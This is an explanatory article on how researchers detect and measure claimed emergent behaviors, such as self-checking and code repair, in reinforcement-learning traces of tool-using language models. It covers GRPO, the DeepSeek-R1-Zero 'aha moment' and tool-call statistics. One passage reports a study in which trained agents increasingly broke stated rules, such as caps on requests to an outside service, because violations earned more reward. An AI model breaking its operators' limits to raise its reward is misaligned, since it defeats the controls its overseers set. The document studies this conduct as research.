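# Detecting and measuring emergent behaviors in tool-use reinforcement learning traces

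## Rollouts, tool calls and what a claim of emergence asserts

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If developers connect it to a tool, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or an image cropper, the model can also write a request to the tool, receive the output and continue writing with that output added to its input. Since early 2025, many research groups have trained models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely.

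Papers on tool-use reinforcement learning often report that new behaviors emerged. For example, a model began to check its answers with code or repair a program after an error message, although nobody had demonstrated or directly rewarded these behaviors. The evidence comes mostly from traces, the recorded content of the model's attempts. Researchers quote traces, count features in them, search them for words, or interrupt an attempt halfway to see what changes. What this evidence can establish depends on how training produces the traces.

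### The training loop

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task sampled from the model, including its text, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. A tool call is a request by the model to run an external program. *VerlTool* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for tool-use reinforcement learning, represents a rollout as an alternating sequence *a*₀, *o*₀, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₙ, where each *a* is text from the model and each *o* is output from a tool. Model text that calls a tool ends with a preset marker, such as the one that closes a code block. The software then pauses the model, runs the call, appends the output and resumes the model. A turn is the model's output between two of these pauses, and it may contain several tool calls.

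Most of the studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a related algorithm. One training step runs as follows.

1. The software samples a group of rollouts for the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. It executes the tool calls as they come and returns the outputs, error messages included.
3. A checking program compares each final answer with the known solution and assigns a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because nothing before the final answer earns a score, this is outcome-based reinforcement learning.
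4. The software computes an advantage for each rollout: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so.

If two rollouts out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

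Training repeats this for hundreds of steps on changing problems. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one of these steps. The starting model is the model when reinforcement learning begins, and studies prepare it differently. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) started with a base model that had only been pretrained. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tuned its model on example traces containing code, a stage called a cold start.

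*Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that standard GRPO applies the same advantage to every token the model wrote in a rollout, so a call that found the answer gets the same credit as a call that did nothing. Over many groups, a helpful call will appear more often in winning rollouts than in losing ones, and training will favor it. But training can also reinforce a harmless habit that appears in the same rollouts. This is the main reason that how often a model makes a call is weak evidence that the call helps.

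When every rollout in a group fails, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes hard problems that stay in this state for many steps. Outcome rewards alone can strengthen a behavior only once it appears in some rollouts that score above their group's average.

Tool outputs stay in the context, where the model can use them, but the training software masks them from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The model did not choose those tokens, and Jiang and colleagues warn that training on them can destabilize the run. *ReToolSQL* (2026) adds that, for an agent that queries databases, an unmasked loss would train the model to predict the rows a query returns, and so to memorize the database. *Search-R1* (2025), a study of models that query a search engine,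 compared training with and without the mask on two model sizes and found that masking gave steadier training and better results. Anyone who measures behavior also needs to separate tool outputs from the model's own tokens, because text such as an interpreter's error message appears in the trace but was not written by the model.

### An invented trace

The following is a made-up rollout for the problem "How many whole numbers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both?"

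1. In turn 1 the model writes a short program that counts the cases and sends it to the interpreter. It has left out a colon, and the interpreter returns "SyntaxError: expected ':'".
2. In turn 2 the model remarks that a colon is missing and sends a repaired program. The output is 401.
3. In turn 3 it writes "Wait, let me verify this another way" and has the interpreter compute 333 + 200 − 2 × 66. The output is again 401.
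4. In turn 4 it gives 401 as its final answer, which is right and earns the reward.

Researchers with different methods would take very different things from it.

| Method | What a researcher would get |
|---|---|
| Trace excerpt | Turn 3, quoted as an example of self-checking |
| Counts | 4 turns, 3 tool calls, 2 calls that ran without error |
| Keyword search | One "wait" and one "verify"; a search for "error" hits only the interpreter's message |
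| Judge (a language model that labels traces) | "Error recovery" in turn 2, "verification" in turn 3 |
| Activation reading (a classifier applied to the model's internal states) | A score at each token, for instance the estimated chance that the current answer is right |
| Forced-answer probe (stopping the rollout and making the model answer at once) | 401 after turn 2, so the check in turn 3 changed nothing here |
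| Value of a single call | The share of right answers among many continuations sampled from just before the call and from just after it |
| Comparison with and without tools | The checkpoint's accuracy over many rollouts, once with the interpreter and once without |
| Control baseline | How often the starting model, or a model from a different training run, writes such a check on the same problems |
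| Repeated runs | Whether training again with another random seed also produces such checks |

The check in turn 3 would look best in a paper, because it contains the telling word and a judge would label it easily. But the repair in turn 2 led to the correct answer. If a researcher had stopped the model after the failed call, it might have answered 467, having subtracted the multiples of 15 once instead of twice. One rollout still cannot settle the value of checking, because the same habit might catch a wrong answer on the next problem. The rows of the table from the comparison with and without tools downward require other rollouts, other models or other training runs, which this trace cannot supply.

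### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "behavior B emerged" contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

An occurrence claim is that the trained model shows behavior B. Supporting it requires a definition of B that two readers would apply the same way, and a count of B over a stated set of rollouts. A single excerpt proves that B is possible, but not how often it happens.

To claim that B emerged during training, a researcher has to show that B was absent or rarer before it. This requires taking the same measurement on the starting model, with the same problems, prompt, tools and sampling settings.

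The claim that reinforcement learning caused a difference in behavior needs a control, a training run that differs only in the ingredient under test. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models that can zoom into an image, then repeated the training with the tool removed. After the repeated training, one of the models used the tool very little at evaluation, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the active tool use that the ordinary run produced.

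The claim of benefit is that B improves results. The evidence for it is a comparison that changes only whether B is present. Showing that rollouts with B are correct more often is not enough, since the model may do B mainly on easy problems.

Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. Let B be the habit from turn 3, checking an answer with a further code call. If B occurs in 60 of 100 rollouts from the final checkpoint and 58 of 100 from the starting model, then B occurs but its frequency has barely changed. This has happened with the best-known claim of emergence, the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) sampled the base model used to train R1-Zero and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem".

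Now suppose the starting model checks in only 10 of 100 rollouts, but the researchers have since added "verify your result with code" to the prompt. With the new prompt, the starting model also reaches 60. The change is real, but the prompt caused it. Training data can mislead in the same way. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the word "wait" across the released checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3. Its rate rose from about 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining that included reasoning traces, before any reinforcement learning. A researcher who compared only an early checkpoint with the final one would attribute to reinforcement learning an increase that came with the mid-training data.

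Suppose instead that the prompt never changed and the control run stays at 10. Then reinforcement learning caused the habit. But if forced-answer probes give 71% accuracy both just before and just after the check, the habit has no measurable benefit. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) reports something close to this for a model that answers questions about spatial relations in images and can zoom in. Under ordinary training, its call rate, the share of rollouts with at least one tool call, fell from about 20% to about 2% while accuracy rose to 59.2%. With a bonus for right answers that involved a tool call, the call rate rose to 100% and accuracy reached 59.9%. Training caused these calls, but accuracy was less than a point higher than without the bonus. The calls were not emergent, because the bonus rewarded them directly. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement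 Learning* (2026) reports that, under a similar bonus, the model often wrote its answer first and used the tool afterwards.

The claims are ordered for convenience, and a later claim does not depend on the earlier ones. For example, a habit that the model picked up in its cold start may be very useful without having emerged.

### New behaviors and amplified ones

"Absent or rarer" covers two findings: appearance, where the starting model never showed the behavior and the trained model does, and amplification, where training made an existing behavior more common. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) uses similar working definitions and reserves "emergence" for a change from zero observed events to some. Shen trained tool-using agents in simulated workflows where breaking a stated rule, such as a cap on requests to an outside service, earned more reward than any permitted strategy.

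Whether a rise in violations counts as amplification or emergence depends on whether the starting count is zero. In one workflow, violations rose from 1 to 48 in 48 attempts, which is amplification. In another they rose from 0 to 2 in 24, which is emergence, although if the two models broke the rule equally often, both violations would still come from the trained model about one time in four. In a third result, violations rose from 0 to 32 in 36 attempts, but this covers only the nine of twelve tasks on which the starting model had committed no violation in four tries each. The rise is far too large for that selection to explain. However, the starting model did break the same rule on the other three tasks, so the behavior was new on those nine tasks but not new to the model.

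A count of zero also depends on how many rollouts the researcher reads. Suppose the starting model checks its answer with code once in a thousand rollouts. A researcher who reads 200 of its traces has an 82% chance of finding no instance. A training step with 16 rollouts for each of 128 problems, the setting Li and colleagues used, yields 2,048 rollouts, and about two of them will contain the check. Training can therefore reinforce a behavior that the researcher recorded as absent. In the idealized model of training that *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes, reinforcement learning cannot create a kind of answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero. But language models give almost any string of text some probability, so "absent" in practice means "too rare to detect in this sample", and a careful paper states its sample size.

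Amplification is the more common finding when the model has had a cold start before reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned model from below one executable call per rollout to about one, while accuracy on arithmetic puzzles improved. Amplification can also result from the mix of training problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained small models that already had several reasoning patterns and found that they learned to use the best-suited pattern for each type of problem. When one type of problem dominated the training set, its pattern came to dominate the traces. A surge in checking may therefore reflect a training set with many problems where checking helps.

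### Gradual and sudden rises

Saying that a behavior "emerged" also suggests that it appeared at a particular moment. *Logic-RL* (2025) looked for such a moment by tracking word frequencies over the first 1,800 training steps. Words such as "check" and "verify" became more common gradually, and some reflection and verification was already present by step 10. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that success on hard programming tasks stayed flat for a long time and then rose abruptly in two model families. These results do not contradict each other, because word use and task success are different measures. An average over many problems can also rise smoothly while individual problems switch abruptly from unsolved to solved at different times.

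Some jumps come from how success is measured. Zhu and colleagues count a problem as solved at a checkpoint if at least one sampled rollout is right. With 64 rollouts, a slow rise in the success rate per rollout from 0.5% to 5% raises the chance that a problem counts as solved from 27% to 96%. Each problem is labeled either solved or unsolved, so its label can only change abruptly. Labels can also change back. In one of their training continuations, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved while 116 went the other way, which suggests that much of the change was due to sampling luck.

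## The "aha moment" and other hand-picked trace excerpts

The best-known report of a sudden new behavior concerns a model that had no tools. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*, applied GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions, an approach called zero-RL. Training rewarded only correct answers and a required format. Over 10,400 steps, the model, named DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. To show how the model's reasoning had changed, the paper printed part of one trace and called it an "aha moment". Feng and colleagues later used the same phrase for an excerpt in which their ReTool model repairs a program.

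### The R1-Zero excerpt

The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, where *a* > 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets *x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + (*a*² − *a*) = 0. After some omitted text, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and that it will go through the problem again step by step. It then squares the original equation again and mentions squaring a second time before the excerpt ends.

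The fourth-degree equation is correct, and the restart repeats the steps that led to it. The visible text therefore doesn't show the model catching an error, trying a new method or reaching a final answer, although the omitted parts may. Guo and colleagues attribute the trace to an intermediate version of the model but don't name the training step. Their caption remarks on the model's "anthropomorphic tone", which is the excerpt's most striking feature.

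The paper supports this claim with word counts. Three experts chose ten reflective words ("wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check"), and their combined count rose five- to sevenfold over training. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The paper concludes that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages.

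However, at step 8,200, at about the time of the spike, they also doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. They report that response length and accuracy both jumped at that step, so some of the extra "waits" may simply come from longer rollouts.

Longer answers could also explain the gradual rise. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared answers to competition problems from before and after R1-Zero's training. Correct answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. If a model used reflective words at a constant rate, their count would also rise eightfold. The two papers used different problems, so their figures aren't exactly comparable, but a five- to sevenfold rise in the count is compatible with no rise in the rate per line.

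### A repaired program in ReTool

In the ReTool excerpt, the model has to count the amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents for which the greedy method uses the fewest possible coins. The coins are worth 1, 10 and 25 cents, and the greedy method always takes the largest coin that fits. The model writes a program that calls a function named "greedy" without defining it, and the interpreter returns an error naming the missing function. The model then writes "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and sends a new version that includes the definition, which runs.

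This is firmer evidence than the R1-Zero excerpt, because the interpreter's output shows that one program failed and the next one worked. The repair's contribution to the answer is less clear. The printed output compares coin counts for only five amounts, but the final answer, 610, depends on all thousand, and the excerpt does not show the step that produced 610.

Feng and colleagues write that the ability emerged "despite the absence of explicit training data for code self-correction". Their reward supports part of this claim, since it depended only on the final answer and gave no credit for code that runs. The cold-start data do not give it the same support.

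1. They gathered written solutions to math problems from public collections, and used human experts and the model DeepSeek-R1 to filter out invalid ones.
2. They had these solutions rewritten with a prompt template that replaces calculations done by hand with code and the interpreter's output.
3. They checked the format of the rewritten traces.
4. They discarded traces whose final answer was wrong.

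None of these steps removes a trace in which a program fails and the next one fixes it, as long as the trace is well formatted and ends with the right answer. The paper describes no search for such traces, so whether the data contained any is unknown. If "explicit" means that nobody wrote examples to teach repair, the statement fits the procedure, but the model may still have seen repairs.

The model could also correct itself in words before reinforcement learning. The paper's before-and-after comparison of reasoning includes an earlier trace with the sentence "Wait, no. Let me recompute each equation properly." The training data for the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, also probably included many exchanges in which programmers fix an undefined name. So at most, reinforcement learning taught the model to apply an existing behavior to a new kind of signal, the interpreter's error message.

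To settle much of this, one could search the cold-start traces for error messages followed by revised code, and also run the cold-start model on the same problems and count how often it repairs a failed program. Feng and colleagues' published curves track the amount of code and how often it runs, but not how often a repair follows a failure.

### What one excerpt can establish

A genuine excerpt establishes only one of the four claims in "behavior B emerged", that B can occur. It is little evidence of how often B occurs. R1-Zero's training used 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over the whole run. A behavior that occurred once in a million rollouts would have occurred about five times, and a paper could have used any of those as its excerpt.

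Showing that a behavior is new, what caused it, or that it helped requires comparisons with other rollouts. For example, R1-Zero's prompt told the model to reason before answering, which may account for some of the reflection. The ReTool repair is stronger evidence of a helpful behavior than a "wait" is, because a crashed program returns no result. But the model could still have abandoned the code and finished by hand.

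Excerpts are still useful for showing what authors mean by a behavior, which a count alone cannot do. They would be more informative if authors stated how many traces they read and how they chose the one they printed. A single excerpt from the starting model is enough to refute the claim that the behavior was absent before training.

### Reflection before training

Critics of the R1-Zero claim used excerpts in the same way. In February 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues published a pilot study as a blog post, *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, arguing that public attempts to reproduce R1-Zero might contain no aha moment because their base models already wrote reflective phrases. The post did not cover the base model that DeepSeek itself had used.

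The same group closed that gap in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* by running DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with R1-Zero's prompt. Partway through an answer about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. The passage sounds as human as the R1-Zero excerpt, although the base model had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

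These examples are hand-picked too, so the group also measured how often reflection occurred. They cross-checked a list of 15 phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", against labels from a judge, and found a fair amount of reflection in the base model. They counted a problem as showing reflection if at least one of eight responses did, which makes reflection look common. If 10% of responses reflect, independently of one another, 57% of problems will count. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so training amplified a behavior that was already there.

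In an appendix, Guo and colleagues suggest that the habit may have come from the pretraining data, which exposed DeepSeek-V3-Base to many reasoning traces. They did not add synthetic text on purpose, but some of the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also tests whether reflection helps R1-Zero. It takes the problems on which at least one of eight responses reflected, samples 100 responses to each, and compares the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the reflecting responses were no more accurate than the others.

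Each comparison stays within one problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain this result. But a model may reflect precisely when its work has gone wrong. Responses with reflection would then start from a worse position, and equal accuracy could hide a benefit. The authors also acknowledge that reflection may help during training by leading the model to try more approaches. They found no clear link between reflection and accuracy, but this does not show that reflection is useless.

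### A definition of the "aha moment"

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a much larger study. It defines a "reasoning shift" as a point in a trace where the model gives up its approach and takes a different one, and an "aha moment" as a shift that comes with success on a problem the model had been failing.

For a given problem, let *P*ₖ be the probability over rollouts sampled from checkpoint *k*, and let *S* = 1 if a rollout contains a shift. Checkpoint *k* has an aha moment on the problem if three conditions hold.

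1. Prior failures: *P*ᵢ(correct) < δ₁ at every earlier checkpoint *i*.
2. Prior stability: *P*ᵢ(*S* = 1) < δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint *i*.
3. Performance gain: *P*ₖ(correct | *S* = 1) − *P*ₖ(correct) > δ₃.

The thresholds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are usually 1/8, and the authors estimated each probability from eight rollouts. In one example, the problem is to find the minimum of 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 4/*c* + 16/*d* for positive numbers that add up to 1. At step 850, one of the eight rollouts abandoned an approach that had led to infinity, switched to a standard inequality and found the right answer, 64. The other seven were wrong. Accuracy was therefore 100% among rollouts with a shift and 12.5% overall, a gain of 87.5 percentage points. The authors print these counts beside the excerpt, so readers can see that the whole gain comes from one rollout.

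The definition clearly improves on an unexplained excerpt because it requires evidence about earlier checkpoints and about accuracy, but it does not establish that the shift caused the success. It is also hard to satisfy with eight rollouts. In the math runs at the highest temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is), about 2.2% of rollouts contained a shift. If shifts occurred independently, 84% of groups of eight would contain none, and the procedure would record no aha moment for those groups. The formal criterion flagged only 1.79% of all samples, partly because the groups were small.

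### A million traces

For the main experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO for up to 1,000 steps on each of three kinds of task: cryptic crossword clues, math problems, and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, starting at step 0, for a total of 20 per run. From each checkpoint, they sampled eight rollouts per problem at each of four temperatures. Including traces from two larger models on math, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, they collected just over a million traces, all from models without tools.

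To find shifts, the authors searched each trace for cue words such as "wait", "actually" or "instead", and then asked GPT-4o whether the approach had changed. They counted a shift only if both tests were positive.

Shifts appeared in 6.31% of all traces. For the 1.5B model, traces with a shift were correct 2.57% of the time, while traces without one were correct 16.44% of the time. This contrast is misleading because about 83% of the model's shifted traces come from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift.

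| Task | Traces | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without | Raw difference | Estimate within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword clues | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% | +10.5 points | +3.3 points (*p* = 0.26) |
| Math | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 points | −8.3 points (*p* < 0.001) |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.02 points | −0.03 points |

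Of the 14 points between the published figures, 11 would appear even if shifts had no effect. If traces with and without a shift had the same accuracy within each task, shifted traces would still come mostly from Rush Hour, the unsolvable puzzle, and pooled accuracy would be about 5.1% with a shift and 16.2% without. When Rush Hour is excluded, the actual figures are about 15% with a shift and 28% without. That gap is still sizable, but it comes almost entirely from math, and in crosswords the shifted traces have the higher raw accuracy.

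The last column of the table corrects for a similar distortion within each task. If shifts occur mostly on hard math problems, traces with a shift will be wrong more often, whatever effect the shift has. The estimates in this column therefore come from a regression with problem fixed effects, which compares traces on the same problem and also adjusts for temperature. In math, the estimated accuracy gap shrinks from 18.4 points to 8.3, so more than half of the raw gap reflects which problems prompted shifts. The crossword estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

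Even the size of the math penalty is uncertain, although the estimate is negative at every temperature. At the highest temperature, with an adjustment for the training step, the penalty is 6.2 points. The same kind of regression gives only 0.3 to 1.1 points at each of the three lower temperatures, although the raw differences there are between 19 and 24 points. The analysis also did not show shifts becoming helpful late in training, as would be expected if the model were learning to catch its own mistakes.

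As with R1-Zero, comparing traces from the same problem cannot rule out that the model shifts because its first approach is failing. A lower success rate in traces with shifts would therefore not show that shifting hurts. Testing whether reconsideration helps requires an experiment that makes the model reconsider.

### Triggered reconsideration

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran one. After the model had answered a problem, they queried it again with the same settings and an added sentence: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." In math, the accuracy of the 1.5B model rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. The gain was 0.45 points in crosswords and 0.01 in Rush Hour.

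The paper also divides the math problems by the model's average uncertainty about its next token during the first attempt. Accuracy rose by 15.4 points on the most uncertain fifth and by 5.8 points on the rest. The most uncertain fifth also started from a lower accuracy, 19.7% against 35.9%, so it had more room to improve.

This result fits the idea that spontaneous shifts are a symptom of trouble better than the idea that changes of mind are harmful. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points from the same sentence, but Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2, so the benefit does not extend to every model. The authors also tried three other wordings, all of them requests to reconsider. There was no neutral sentence for comparison, so the gain may come from a second attempt at the problem rather than from the suggestion that something was wrong.

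### DeepSeek-R1 and the limits of the study

The paper also applies its method to DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero that had a cold start, and reports two incompatible shift rates for it in math. The main text puts the rate between 0.00% and 0.25%, depending on the temperature. One table gives 4.96% overall, and another gives 4.70% to 5.17% at individual temperatures. The tables agree with each other, since the counts at the four temperatures they share add up to 793 shifts in 16,000 traces, or 4.96%. The figure in the text is the one to discard, and may be left over from an earlier draft. The discrepancy matters because the text dismisses the model's shifts as too few to analyze, while the tables contain about 200 at each temperature. Traces with shifts were right 20.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for traces without them.

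A more serious problem with these numbers is that DeepSeek-R1 was not working under its normal conditions. Its accuracy was around 54%, whereas Guo and colleagues report 97.3% on the same set of 500 math problems, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The math prompt in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro sets a limit of 750 tokens, which would leave little room for the long reasoning in which R1 models reflect. Strict answer matching may also have lowered the accuracy. The shift detector read only the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning, less than the average length of a correct R1-Zero answer. The test therefore provides little evidence of how DeepSeek-R1 reflects when it has enough space.

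The models that the authors trained themselves are small, between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and improved little. The 1.5B model rose from 31% to 35% in math and from 7.7% to 10% in crosswords, and stayed near zero in Rush Hour. R1-Zero gained 62 points on a hard competition in ten times as many steps. Useful shifts might appear only with longer training that produces larger gains, and a study of models that barely improved cannot rule this out.

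The prompts also encouraged the behavior under study. The crossword prompt told the model to start again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, and included a worked example of a rejected first attempt. The math prompt told the model to repeat its steps if it found an error. Many of the shifts may result from following these instructions, so their frequency does not show how often the models would change course without them.

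A model can change its approach without announcing it, and a detector that starts from cue words will miss this. Human readers checked 100 traces that contained no cue words and found no shifts. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because if 3% of such traces contained a silent shift, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. A 3% rate would be higher than the total rate of shifts the detector found in math.

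## Counting tool calls, turns and code

Counts over many rollouts show how often a behavior occurs, which excerpts cannot. Tool use is easier to count than reflection because the software that runs the tools logs every request and its result, while someone has to judge whether a "wait" marks a real change of mind. Researchers studying tool-use reinforcement learning often plot these counts over training and interpret an increase as growing skill.

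### Definitions

A sample has *N* rollouts, and *M* of them contain at least one tool call. Rollout *i* has *t*ᵢ turns, *c*ᵢ tool calls and *l*ᵢ lines of code, and *e*ᵢ of its calls run without an error. It is *L*ᵢ tokens long, and its first call starts at token *f*ᵢ. The sums run over all *N* rollouts.

| Count | Formula |
|---|---|
| Call rate | *M* / *N* |
| Calls per rollout | Σ*c*ᵢ / *N* |
| Calls per tool-using rollout | Σ*c*ᵢ / *M* |
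| Turns per rollout | Σ*t*ᵢ / *N* |
| Calls per turn | Σ*c*ᵢ / Σ*t*ᵢ |
| Execution pass rate | Σ*e*ᵢ / Σ*c*ᵢ |
| Lines of code per rollout | Σ*l*ᵢ / *N* |
| Position of the first call | Mean of *f*ᵢ / *L*ᵢ over the *M* rollouts with a call |

The invented rollout about multiples of 3 and 5 has 3/4 = 0.75 calls per turn and an execution pass rate of 2/3, or 67%.

Calls per rollout equals the call rate times the calls per tool-using rollout. It also equals turns per rollout times calls per turn. The factors can move in opposite directions, so a paper that plots only one can mislead. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PRIOR*. They fine-tuned one image-reading model on three sets of example traces that differed in the number of calls per tool-using trace. They then gave all three versions the same reinforcement learning. The table shows each version before and after that training,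 on 6,431 test questions.

| Calls in each tool-using example | Call rate | Calls per tool-using rollout | Calls per rollout | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% → 75.0% | 1.21 → 1.32 | 0.82 → 0.99 | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% → 20.8% | 3.98 → 3.03 | 2.33 → 0.63 | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | 5.59 → 6.32 | 2.83 → 0.34 | 66.2% |

In the last row, the model almost stopped using tools, but the few rollouts that still used them contained more calls than before. A plot of only calls per tool-using rollout would therefore make tool use appear to have increased. That average now covers about 350 questions instead of about 3,250, and those questions may be unusual. On the training problems, the same average fell from roughly four to between 2.3 and 3.5. The three versions ended within 1.5 points of each other in accuracy, with call rates from 5% to 75%.

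Turns are harder to compare between studies. Many agents run inside a harness, a program that manages the model's tools and context. *OPENFORGE RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for training agents inside harnesses, warns that harnesses define a turn inconsistently. The same work may therefore count as ten turns in one harness and five in another.

### The curves in ToRL and ReTool

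In the ToRL study, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% over the first 100 training steps. Training amplified a behavior the model already had, and the prompt explicitly asked the model to "integrate natural language reasoning with programs". Li and colleagues nevertheless write that the model's tool-use behaviors "emerge without explicit instruction".

They also report two ratios intended to measure effective code. The first is the share of generated code that the interpreter executed successfully. By default, the software ran only one program per response and ignored the rest. If the ignored programs count as not executed, which is the most natural reading, a model that writes three programs per response scores at most one third, while a model that writes only one can score 100%. The ratio can therefore rise just because the model writes fewer programs that the software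 would ignore.

The second is the "before final answer" ratio, the share of code that the model writes before giving its final answer. This ratio counts code that only checks a finished answer as ineffective. Yet the paper also presents checking with code as an emergent behavior, and includes a trace in which the model states an answer, runs a check and changes the answer. That check comes before the final answer only if the second answer is treated as the final one. Both ratios rose during training, and the paper concludes that the model learned to reduce ineffective code, but the ratios record only whether code ran and where it appeared in the response.

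For ReTool, Feng and colleagues ran each saved checkpoint on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. By the end of training:

- nearly 98% of responses contained code;
- the average number of lines of code had grown almost fivefold;
- the number of correct programs over the whole test set had risen from about 1,000 to 5,000;
- the average response had shrunk from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000;
- code started earlier in the response.

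They attribute the shorter responses mainly to code replacing long calculations by hand, which is plausible. They also take the growth in lines as a sign of more complex code, but the number of lines and the number of correct programs both grew fivefold. If the line count is a total per response, the average program stayed about the same length, and the model may just have written more programs. The published figures don't settle this, because the count of correct programs leaves out the ones that failed.

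Another of their curves tracks how often the last program in a response runs without errors. In correct responses it nearly always did, while in wrong responses the rate fell over training. The fall could come from a change in which problems the model gets wrong, even if its code is no worse. Suppose the last program runs in 95% of wrong responses to easy problems and 70% of wrong responses to hard ones. If the wrong responses are split equally between easy and hard problems at first, the overall rate is 82.5%. Once the model solves all the easy problems, the rate drops to 70%, although its code for hard problems hasn't changed for the worse.

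### How counts move without a new skill

**Selection among existing rollouts.** Hu and colleagues analyze an idealized version of training in which the possible rollouts for a problem never change and only their probabilities do. Let *I* be the call rate, *C* the accuracy of rollouts with a call and *D* the accuracy of rollouts without one. The call rate then changes at the speed

d*I*/d*t* = *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*),

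so it rises whenever rollouts with calls are right more often than rollouts without. Wrong rollouts eventually disappear, and the call rate approaches the share of calls among the rollouts that were right at the start. Suppose that 40 of 100 rollouts contain code and 24 of these are right, while only 6 of the other 60 are. Code appears in 24 of the 30 right rollouts, so the call rate will climb from 40% to 80%. That is the same rise as in ToRL, but every program the model writes at the end is one it could already write at the beginning.

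The prompt affects how often a model writes code. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) inserted one sentence at the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that proposed solving the problem with several Python calls. On 100 problems, the share of responses with code rose from 50% to 90% without any training. Hints also affect what a model seems able to do before training. In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), a model given hints to use code solved 36% of the training problems with code, but not in words alone, at step 0. The paper interprets later rises in lines of code and in the share of lines that ran as an "enhanced capability for tool use", although the model had some of this capability from the start.

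In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a model made three to five tool calls per problem in a training stage that gave no bonus for them, while a model trained only on accuracy stayed near one. An earlier stage had rewarded tool calls directly, so someone who saw only the later stage could mistake the habit for emergent behavior. When the earlier reward covered any call, useful or not, the model called tools very often, and many of the calls were redundant.

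A model's call rate can depend on the sampling temperature. Suppose that on every problem a model starts a program with probability 0.6 and otherwise continues in words. Its call rate is 60% at temperature 1 and 100% at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely continuation. Li and colleagues trained ToRL at temperature 1 and tested it at temperature 0, so a call rate from training would not be comparable with one from the tests.

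**Call limits and truncated rollouts.** A call limit can change the average number of tool calls even when the model stays the same. Suppose four rollouts would make 2, 4, 6 and 20 calls without a limit, an average of 8. With a limit of 8 calls the average is 5, and with a limit of 16 it is 7. If the researchers discard the truncated rollout, the average is 4 under either limit.

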